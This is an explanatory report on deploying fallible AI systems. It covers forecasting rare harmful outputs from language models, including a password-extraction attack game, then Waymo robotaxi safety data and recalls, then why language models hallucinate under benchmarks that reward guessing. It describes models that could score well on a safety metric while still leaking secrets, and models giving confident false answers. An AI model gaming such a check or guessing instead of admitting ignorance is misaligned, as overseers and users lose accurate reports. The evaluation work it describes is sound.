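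Innocent rewording greatly changed the estimated chance of a harmful answer. A second model paraphrased each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about 5 in a trillion. For the most effective paraphrase, it was 1.5 in 1,000, or 300 million times as high. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond when a million users make the same request in their own words.

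The researchers then used 30% of the paraphrased requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. But the test was easy, because the unseen set was only a little over twice as large as the set used for prediction, and the random split meant that most unseen requests closely resembled some in that set.

The method needs access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators usually can't use it on commercial models. It also relies on a second model to judge which answers are harmful, and that model makes mistakes. The tests covered single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering. Agents that take hundreds of steps would be harder to evaluate.

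### When extrapolation breaks

Jones and colleagues assumed that test and deployment queries come from the same source. Even when they do, the forecast can fail, because a small test may lack a whole kind of query that a large deployment contains. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably include none of these prompts, while a deployment of ten billion will include about a hundred. The riskiest prompts in the test then belong to a different population from the riskiest in deployment, so a line fitted to the first group does not predict the risk of the second.

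Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts of the worst case on messages that people had sent to chatbots and that a filter had marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and in one example it was too low by a factor of about 60.

The earlier forecasts had shown no such bias, perhaps because all the queries about a given substance came from one model following one set of instructions. Real users are more varied. Schwarzer and Niekum also explain why forecasts on uniform data tend to be slightly too high. The highest score in a test is, on average, rarer than its rank suggests, which tilts the fitted line upwards. If the true tail is curved rather than straight, the error can go in either direction.

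A forecaster that sees only common inputs cannot predict a failure on rare ones if the two are unrelated, so Schwarzer and Niekum tried changing the model instead. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large stand-in for deployment. They made a forecast from the test set, measured its error on the stand-in, and adjusted the model to reduce that error.

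A model can become more predictable by becoming worse, for example by failing on common inputs as badly as on rare ones. In one run without a safeguard, the forecast error shrank, but the highest probability of the failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The researchers then allowed only adjustments that would lower a risk score.

One test of the method used a game in which a small language model must keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were strong attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually had none and a deployment set of 891 usually had at least one. On passwords not seen in training, the method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, and so the error itself by a factor of about eight. Ordinary safety training reduced the worst-case risk by about as much as the method did, but it cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6. On real toxic prompts, a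 version of the method that changed the model very little cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and the forecast improved on 33 of 40 sets of prompts.

The model may learn to do well on the score without becoming safer. The password score covered only the first word of a reply, so a model could have scored well and still leaked the password a sentence later. In a check of 8,064 longer replies from a larger model, 388 leaked the password before training and none did afterwards.

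The models in these training experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems. The training also requires a collection of prompts as large as a deployed model would receive, including the rare kinds, at least for the tasks used in training. Developers who have such a collection can use the training to make later forecasts from small tests more trustworthy. The training gives no assurance about kinds of failure that nobody has yet collected an example of.

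## Robotaxis: a better crash record and repeated odd failures

Waymo's robotaxis are the best-documented case for testing the arguments about deployment. Over 271 million miles without a human driver, they had far fewer injury crashes than people would have had on the same streets. In 2026 they also drove into closed freeway lanes at least 24 times, 11 of them after Waymo had changed the software to prevent this.

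### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Robotaxi and human crash counts are hard to compare because companies that run driverless cars report scrapes that most people would never report to the police. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions (excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists), every vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile per hour. Waymo therefore bases its main comparisons on crashes that injured somebody or set off an airbag.

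The company counts its own crashes using the reports that every operator must file with NHTSA. The reports are public, so outsiders can repeat the count. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage from the same cities, limited to passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use. It leaves out freeways. Both counts include every crash, regardless of who was at fault.

Some parts of a city are more dangerous than others, and a taxi service goes where its customers are. Waymo adjusts the human rate to allow for this. In simplified form, if $r_j$ is the human crash rate in area $j$ and $w_j$ is the share of Waymo's miles driven there, the benchmark is

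$$r_{\text{benchmark}}=\sum_j w_j\,r_j.$$

Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and drive a quarter of their miles downtown. Their citywide average is three. A robotaxi that drives three quarters of its miles downtown should be compared with a rate of five, which is what human drivers would average with that mix. If the robotaxi has four crashes per million miles, its rate is higher than the citywide human average but lower than the rate for people driving the same mix of streets.

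Waymo also corrects for crashes that were not reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police count by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. This estimate is national, and the true share may vary by city. Without the correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, although some of those probably go unreported too.

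### Results through June 2026

At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes over the distance Waymo's cars drove. The cars had about 183.

| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, human benchmark | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1.95 | 0.56 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% |
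| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 2.49 | 0.86 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.25 | 0.52 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 6.44 | 0.81 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |

Waymo's injury crash rate varies fairly little between cities, while the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. San Francisco accounts for over half of the crashes expected of human drivers, so an error in its benchmark would affect the overall comparison more than an error in any other city's. But even if people in San Francisco crashed as rarely as people in Phoenix, Waymo's cars would have had about 71% fewer injury crashes overall than the human benchmark.

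Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody, 95% fewer than the expected 58. With so few crashes, the estimate is uncertain. Three crashes are consistent with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 over that distance, so the true reduction could be between 85% and 99%. Waymo also needs a police report to confirm that an injury was serious, and it marks a case as unknown if it can't get one in time. Three more confirmed cases would lower the reduction to 90%.

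The trend is encouraging, though. Figures that Waymo had published by March 2026 imply three of these crashes against 38 expected. In the miles added since then, human drivers would have had about 20 more, and Waymo has so far confirmed none. (The mileage is still too small to show how much the cars reduce deaths.)

The improvement depends heavily on the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, while human drivers would have had 404. The cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93 for human drivers. Rear-end injury crashes fell less, from an expected 169 to 88. They now make up nearly half of the cars' injury crashes, partly because a car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it.

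### The insurance institute's count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, published its own analysis, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The analysis used the federal crash reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies filed from 2021 to 2024. It excluded hundreds of duplicates, as well as incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash took place.

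That left 736 crashes. The researchers read the description of each one and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They assumed a crash would be reported if an airbag went off, but not if somebody complained of pain but left the scene. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only 22% of the crashes met this test. Waymo's cars, with no human driver, were in 64 of these over about 50 million miles.

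Waymo's robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same places and years had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The robotaxi rate is based on 64 crashes, so from chance alone the true reduction could be anywhere between about 60% and 76%.

The rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but that is very weak evidence because Waymo had driven little there and had not yet fully opened its service. Waymo's later figures for Austin, in the table above, show 84% fewer injury crashes over 21 million miles.

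Where the two studies overlap, their results are close, with IIHS finding 81% fewer injury crashes and Waymo finding 82%. This makes it unlikely that Waymo's statistical choices created the result. But both studies rely on Waymo's own crash reports and mileage, so errors in that data are still possible.

Some features of the IIHS study probably make Waymo look worse than it is. People don't report around half of all crashes, including many they should, but the study counted every Waymo crash that a reasonable person would have reported. TechSpot notes that Waymo's cars did not use highways, where crash rates are lower than on city streets. If the human crash rate includes highway miles, it is a stricter standard than the rate for city driving alone.

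The researchers could have made the judgement about a reasonable person differently. But even if they had wrongly dismissed as many of Waymo's crashes as they counted, its rate would be 2.56, still 37% below the human rate. A more general objection is that both studies include drunk, tired and distracted drivers in the human average. Waymo still has a better injury record when compared with careful drivers, as Goodall's figures showed.

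Waymo's cars had a larger share of their crashes in the dark than human drivers did, even though their lasers and radar don't need daylight. The cars may be worse at driving in the dark, or they may just do more of their driving at night, which would raise that share even if their crash rate in the dark were no higher.

Teoh and colleagues warn that reading crash descriptions by hand will not be sustainable as fleets grow. The institute's president, David Harkey, said the current data collection system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. This is a problem for expanding in stages, because a regulator needs up-to-date crash rates to decide whether to allow the next stage.

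### Tesla's missing mileage

Tesla began carrying passengers in robotaxis in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the car to supervise. Its crash record can't be compared with Waymo's, because companies have to report crashes but not how far their cars drove or whether a person was supervising. IIHS found that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, and that nobody can therefore work out other companies' crash rates.

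A crash count means little without the distance driven. Ten crashes over ten million miles would be a lower rate than the human one in the IIHS study, but over one million miles they would be more than twice the human rate. Supervised miles are harder to interpret, because an employee who takes over in time prevents a crash that would otherwise have been counted. Waymo's results are good evidence about its own cars, but they don't show that other companies' cars are safe.

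### Closed freeway lanes in spring 2026

Waymo began taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025. Its human benchmark covers only surface streets, so the 82% and 95% reductions are not evidence about its freeway driving.

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign and into a planned construction zone. Eight days later, five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had better ways of handling closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure into lanes where construction was under way. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, said it "started freaking out" as the lanes merged.

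According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote and submitted, the company stopped driverless freeway trips on 19 May and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 cars. In the United States, a recall is a formal admission of a safety defect. Waymo owns all the recalled cars and is fixing them with a software update, so they don't have to be brought in for repair.

The new software was better at recognising freeway construction zones, gave them priority over other freeway hazards, and slowed the car down if it might be in one. Waymo also improved its tracking of planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one. By 29 June every driverless car had the update. Waymo says it began returning to freeways on 25 June, and Sataua reports that rides came back gradually from late July.

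Twelve of the 13 spring entries happened on two days. The failures cluster because a closure stays in place for hours, and every car that arrives encounters the same signs with the same software. This suggests a simple protection, which is to route the rest of the fleet away from a place as soon as one car fails there.

### The November entries and California's ban

On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to get past a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the car moved briefly onto the shoulder. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

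California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways in an order that took effect on 11 November and became public on the 17th. The order covers both driverless testing and the passenger service, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV told KQED that the freeway operations were "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working, despite restrictions and corrections made after the May incidents (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

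Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, which the order did not cover. It described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". It still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Before the ban is lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. The DMV has set no timetable.

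On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering its entire fleet of 4,488 cars. The one for closed freeway lanes lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The first eight presumably include the three cars on Route 101. Waymo's interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways, and as of 30 November it was still working on a permanent one.

The other recall concerns people who direct traffic by hand. A Waymo had followed an officer's directions at a junction, then something briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had already finished updating the software on 6 November. A human driver would normally remember the instruction if a lorry briefly blocked their view of the officer.

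### Stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, drivers generally have to stop and wait until the lights go off and the arm folds back. In the autumn of 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped for school buses but drove on too early.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), also in Waymo's words, explains the cause. Waymo had designed its cars not to get in the way of priority vehicles such as buses, and this design had not caused the problem before. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, when a car was waiting for a school bus, its software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus and moved it out of the way.

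The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to five miles per hour and then passed a school bus that still had its stop arm out. Engineers found the cause in October. Waymo released a fix between 5 and 17 November, and in December it recalled 3,067 cars. By then police had issued 12 citations for such passes, and nobody had been hit.

This is a clear example of Reimer's worry about old mileage. The cars' earlier successes with school buses were evidence about the software that Waymo's release replaced. The update was meant to improve the cars' predictions of other road users, and it may well have done so on average.

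The repair does not seem to have been enough either. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering nearly 3,000 cars into whether the repair had failed. Most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the repair. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are separately investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica.

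### Why the mistakes came back

A closed freeway lane is often smooth, empty and wide enough for a car, and only the cones and signs distinguish it from an open one. The road beside a stopped school bus can also be clear before any child steps out, as can the gap beside a patrol car that is holding back traffic. Software that is very good at avoiding objects can still drive into these places because nothing is in the way. To stay out, it needs a rule against entering and a way to detect, from a few cones or a wave of the hand, that the rule applies.

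Cones and hand signals are also temporary, so they are not on the map, and crews set out closures differently. Training data contain many junctions but few rolling roadblocks. Koopman's distinction between a fixed stop sign and one that a worker holds on a loose pole illustrates the same difficulty.

Another cause, judging by Waymo's own explanations, was that the software put the wrong rule first when two sensible rules conflicted. On the freeway, the cars either prioritised avoiding other hazards too much over staying out of construction zones or failed to recognise the zone at all. Beside the school bus, the rule against blocking a bus overrode the rule to stay stopped.

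Floods may be a similar case. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that detected water across a lane on a higher-speed road and slowed but did not stop. Driving into deep water is dangerous, but so is stopping in fast traffic.

Conflicts between rules are hard to test for because there are so many possible ones. A car with 50 rules has 1,225 pairs that might conflict, and most pairs will rarely come up together. An engineer who corrects which rule takes priority in one pair can leave the other pairs as they were, or break one that used to work.

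According to Koopman's *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Waymo kept operating after saying it had fixed its problems with floods, school buses and construction zones, and more incidents followed in all three cases. He wrote this after the June recall, and the October and November entries have since strengthened his case. He also noted that all three recalls came only after prominent news stories, though he said this may be a coincidence.

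Koopman doubts that a company can track hazards in real time well enough to keep its cars away from all of them. After its cars entered closures in Phoenix in April, Waymo added measures to keep them out, but a month later its cars drove between cones in the Bay Area. Koopman has also suggested that Waymo's single learned system may make such faults harder to repair. This is plausible, but according to the school bus report, engineers traced one fault to a specific interaction and corrected it, so at least some faults can evidently be diagnosed. It is not yet clear why the June software failed.

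A repair to a rare failure can also look successful by luck. In the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, there were three days on which cars entered closed lanes, or about one every 13 days. Counting days is fairer here than counting cars, because cars that meet the same closure are not independent tests. If Waymo had installed a repair that did nothing and then watched for two weeks, it would have had about a one-in-three chance of seeing no entries. By the rule of three, it would need 38 days without an entry, with driving on the same scale, to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen even slightly, and a company that wants to restore its service will be tempted to stop watching sooner.

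### How much comfort to take from the lack of injuries

Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the 11 autumn entries into closed lanes, and its recall report on the 13 spring entries mentions none. Besides luck, this is because closed lanes have little traffic and the cars could still detect and avoid people and vehicles, as Waymo also stressed about the school buses. A car that wrongly treats a closed lane as open can still brake for a worker standing in it.

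But 11 entries are far too few to show that an entry is safe. If each had a 24% chance of injuring somebody, all 11 would still have a 5% chance of passing without an injury. With the 13 entries from spring included, the same calculation gives 12% instead of 24%. The true figure is probably much lower, since the cars can detect people, but the entries alone don't show that.

A crash would also be more severe than on a city street. A car at freeway speed needs far more distance to stop, and road workers have no vehicle around them for protection. Waymo's excellent record with pedestrians comes from streets where its cars drive more slowly and where pedestrians are common in the training data.

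### What follows for deployment

The record on surface streets strongly supports deploying a machine once it does less total harm than human drivers. Keeping the cars in testing until odd failures disappeared would have led to about 841 more injury crashes, assuming human drivers would have covered the same miles instead. Even if each of the 24 entries into closed lanes had a 24% chance of injuring somebody, they would have been expected to cause about six injury crashes. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, told Smart Cities Dive that data from millions of miles should count for more than "a single viral video".

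That argument is much weaker on freeways. No published human benchmark exists for Waymo's freeway driving. People crash less often per mile on highways than on city streets, so Waymo can prevent fewer crashes per mile there, and any crashes its own faults cause offset a larger share of that benefit. Somebody who cares only about total harm can therefore support California's ban without contradicting themselves, because it leaves the street service alone. A drawback of the ban is that some passengers will make the same trip with a human driver.

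People who want near-perfect reliability before deployment predicted that strange failures would persist despite a good average, and that fixing them one at a time would be slow. The freeway entries fit that prediction, but they don't show that every driverless service should wait. The DMV accepted a service with known faults for months, and acted when the same fault came back after a repair.

People also drive into closed lanes and pass stopped school buses, so a comparison with human drivers would help here. Before the December recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided on a recall anyway. That decision seems right, because a fault in shared software can recur at any stop the fleet passes, while a human offender endangers the children at one stop.

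Engineers who put protections around a fallible model most need to know why several layers failed together. Waymo had software to recognise closures, a system for tracking planned ones and remote staff to help. If the car doesn't recognise a closure and nobody has entered it on the map, all three may stay idle, much as one cause defeated several protections in the Cruise crash and the San Francisco power cut. Only the crudest layer, a ban on freeways, has reliably kept the cars out of closed lanes.

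A better safety layer would be independent of the car's perception of the scene. For instance, a road crew could put a radio transmitter on the truck that lays the cones, and cars could treat its signal as a barrier. This would need cooperation from every highway authority and would not help where a crew had no transmitter, but it would fail for different reasons than the cameras do.

Waymo's current tests with specialists behind the wheel can provide some of the missing evidence, because a specialist who takes over at a closure records a failure before it endangers anybody. But even 300 closures in a row without help would not rule out a failure rate of about 1%, and if the full fleet met 100 closures a day, that rate would mean one car entering a closure every day. To show that this would happen less than once a year, the cars would have to get through about 110,000 closures without a mistake.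 The DMV can't realistically demand that many, so any return to the freeways will probably depend on a smaller test and on limits to how many cars can make the same mistake before somebody stops them.

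## Language models: more knowledge and persistent hallucination

A chatbot's mistake is harder to see than a robotaxi driving into a closed lane, because a false sentence looks just like a true one. People who ask because they don't know the answer will have trouble noticing the error. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

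Researchers call a plausible falsehood like this a hallucination. The team, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argues that models hallucinate because learning to imitate text makes some errors almost unavoidable, and because the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing.

### From judging statements to generating them

Developers first train a base model to imitate a huge body of text, then refine it into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model would make errors even if every sentence in its training text were true.

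They compare writing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is true. In their test of the easier task, half the items are true statements of the sort found in the training text, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any base model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every possible statement. If there are $|\mathcal{E}|$ plausible falsehoods, the model counts as judging a statement true when it gives that statement a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$.

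Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share of test items that the model misjudges (the letters stand for "Is-It-Valid"), $\text{err}$ the share of its own output that is false, and $|\mathcal{V}|$ the number of true statements. Then

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the gap between how often the model generates statements it judges valid and how often the training text contains them.

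If the model accepts a tenth of the falsehoods, these make up more than a tenth of its output, because each has a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. If it also rejects true statements that account for a tenth of the training text, and it imitates that text well, about a tenth of its output consists of statements it rejects. The true statements among these make up at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of the output, because each has a probability of $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ or less, and the rest are false. So about a fifth of the output is false, although the model misjudged only a tenth of the test.

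A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is about half a percent. If the model misjudges 10% of the items and $\delta$ is negligible, at least 19.5% of its responses are wrong.

A base model should have a small $\delta$. If it gave too much probability to the statements it classifies as valid, scaling that probability down would lower its training loss, so training would correct this. A model that responds "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but it has a large $\delta$ because it imitates the training text poorly. The bound therefore applies only to models that imitate the text well.

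### Facts that appear only once

When statements follow a pattern, as English spelling does, a model can judge new examples correctly. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if the training text never mentions somebody's birthday, the model can only guess it.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts of this sort the training text has missed by counting those it contains exactly once. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If many facts appear only once, many others probably narrowly failed to appear at all. In the notation used earlier for rare situations, the expected share of examples that appear once is

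$$\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^{n-1},$$

which is almost the same as $U(n)$, the expected share of future situations of a kind never seen.

Call the observed share the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$. With $N$ training examples and at least $|\mathcal{E}|$ wrong answers to each question, the error rate satisfies, with at least 99% probability,

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}-\delta.$$

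If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The guaranteed minimum gets close to 20% only with a lot of data. With a million examples, the term in $N$ alone subtracts 12 percentage points, leaving a minimum of about 8%. With 100 million, the minimum is 18%. The researchers also prove that a well-calibrated model can keep its error rate down to roughly the singleton rate, so the bound can't be much higher.

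Better models can eliminate some hallucinations that have other causes. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted 1. But reasoning cannot supply a birthday that was never in the training text.

### How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

When developers refine a base model, they could teach it to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, which uses a graded scale, may still score that response below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

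Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 questions and both answer 600 correctly. Model A abstains on the other 400, while Model B guesses and gets 40 of them right. Under right-or-wrong grading, B scores 640 and A scores 600, so a developer who wants to top the leaderboard would choose B, even though it gives 360 false answers.

The proposed repair is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$, then answering with confidence $p$ earns $p-(1-p)\lambda$ on average. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence $t$, the average has to be zero at $p=t$:

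$$t-(1-t)\lambda=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda=\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above a confidence of | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 600 | 640 |
| 1 | 50% | 600 | 280 |
| 3 | 75% | 600 | −440 |
| 9 | 90% | 600 | −2,600 |

Kalai and colleagues state a penalty of 2 for 75% confidence, but their formula gives 3. The formula restates the earlier break-even failure rate, with a success worth 1 and a failure worth $-\lambda$.

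They want benchmarks to state the threshold in each question's instructions. A model that adjusts its caution to the stated threshold can then score best at every threshold. Without a stated threshold, a cautious model would score best under some penalties and a bolder one under others, and developers could keep arguing about which penalty was fair.

The researchers prove their theory of base models, but their explanation of why hallucination persists after refinement is an argument about incentives. The argument is plausible, since companies do advertise benchmark scores, but it doesn't show how much hallucination would disappear if the scoring changed. The researchers also point out that web search doesn't remove the incentive, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing.

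### Training models to abstain

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tried this kind of scoring as a training method for two small models, Granite and Qwen, using multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one −1, and "I don't know" a reward $r$ that the researchers varied. Answering has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" when the model's confidence in its answer, $p$, satisfies $p-(1-p)>r$, or equivalently $p>(1+r)/2$.

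| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0% | 61 / 39 / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7% | 60 / 33 / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78% | 56 / 27 / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100% | 48 / 10 / 41% |

The top row fits the theory. Blind guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so abstaining never improves a model's expected score, and neither model abstained.

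Before this training, and with no option to abstain, Qwen was right on 67.5% of questions and wrong on 32.5%. With the highest reward, it gave 19.5 percentage points fewer right answers and 22.2 points fewer wrong ones. This change is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 0.88 times as much harm as a right answer does good, a condition that most medical questions meet. Granite learned to abstain on every question, which made it useless. The test had only about 100 questions, so the percentages could easily be off by several points.

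The method did worse on open-ended mathematics problems, where Granite never abstained after training. Granite had so rarely answered "I don't know" that the training had almost no abstentions to reward. Showing it examples of abstention first helped but lowered its accuracy.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked inside ten small models for the cause of unwarranted answers. Their unanswerable questions either had no definite answer or lacked the necessary information. Just before a model began its reply, they compared its strongest tendency to answer with its strongest tendency to abstain. On average, this comparison correctly ranked an answerable question against an unanswerable one about 81% of the time. So the models had some internal sign that a question was unanswerable, yet they still leaned towards answering 27% of such questions.

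A small set of components, typically about 5% of the total, had the most influence on whether a model answered or abstained. Those in earlier layers pushed towards answering, and those in later layers pushed towards abstaining, often too weakly. A simple classifier based on these components decided correctly 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did and cut needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5. This suggests that some hallucination can be fixed without teaching the model new facts. But these questions had missing information, and the signs that a model should abstain may be weaker when a fact is merely unfamiliar, such as an obscure birthday.

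### Knowledge and hallucination as separate quantities

The testing company Artificial Analysis measures the two separately. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its benchmark of 6,000 questions with short, exact answers, on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models get no web search or other tools, and their instructions tell them to abstain rather than answer wrongly. Another model sorts the responses into correct ($c$), partly correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) and not attempted ($a$). From these counts come three measures:

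$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{c+p+i+a},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a},$$

$$\text{net score}=100\times\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, so it describes what a model does when it can't give the right answer. The net score subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score when the model is more than 50% confident.

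Here are some results from early 2026, with accuracy and hallucination rates from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* and the other two columns calculated from them:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 91% | 40% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 50% | 22% | 33 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 14% | 25% | 21% | −8 |
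| Gemma 3 270M | 1% | 32% | 32% | −31 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8% | 99% | 91% | −83 |

Google's two Gemini models answered nearly the same number of questions correctly, but the newer one gave only slightly more than half as many wrong answers. The tiny Gemma 3 270M answered almost nothing correctly but had a lower hallucination rate than either, because it left most questions without a full answer. A model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero. In November 2025, that net score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested.

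In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in accuracy, at 79%, and in net score, at 67. The net score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so the model answered 12% of all questions wrongly. Since 21% of its responses were not correct, the most knowledgeable model still has a hallucination rate of 12/21, meaning it gives a wrong answer to about 57% of the questions it can't get right. (Because the published scores are rounded, the rate could be between 51% and 63%.) Leaving aside partly correct answers, about one in eight of the answers it gives is wrong.

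Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4%, so it answers fewer than 4% of all questions wrongly, whatever its accuracy. But its accuracy must be lower than Fable's. Fable, at different settings, has the three highest net scores, from 64 to 67, and a model with a 4% hallucination rate could rank below them only if its accuracy were under about 66%.

Which model is better depends on how serious an error is. Suppose Carbon's accuracy is 60%, which would make its wrong answers 1.6% of all questions. Fable is then better if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 1.8 times the reward for a right one, and Carbon is better if it is more. At a penalty of 9 times the reward, which makes answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence, Carbon would score 46 and Fable −29. However, Fable might well abstain more if the instructions stated that penalty.

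Scores on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* have improved quickly. In November 2025 the highest accuracy was 39% and the highest net score was 4.8. By April 2026 these had risen to 57% and 33, and the lowest hallucination rate was 17%. In December the highest accuracy was 79%, the highest net score was 67 and the lowest hallucination rate was 4%. The December version of the test dropped the questions most models had mastered, so the improvement since April is larger than these figures show.

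A low rate is still not very informative by itself. The third-lowest rate in December, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough for a phone. On the earlier version of the test, models of about that size got only 5–7% of questions right.

The hallucination rate also covers fewer and harder questions as a model improves, so it can rise even when the model gives no more wrong answers. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's overall ranking of models now gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucination. That is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, since false answers now count against models on a prominent leaderboard. But if a model with 79% right, 12% wrong and 9% unanswered learns the answers to a ninth of the questions it skipped, its accuracy rises to 80% and its hallucination rate rises from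 57% to 60%. It gains 0.10 points in the overall ranking for accuracy and loses 0.14 for hallucination, so learning new facts lowers its score. A fixed penalty for each wrong answer would avoid this.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

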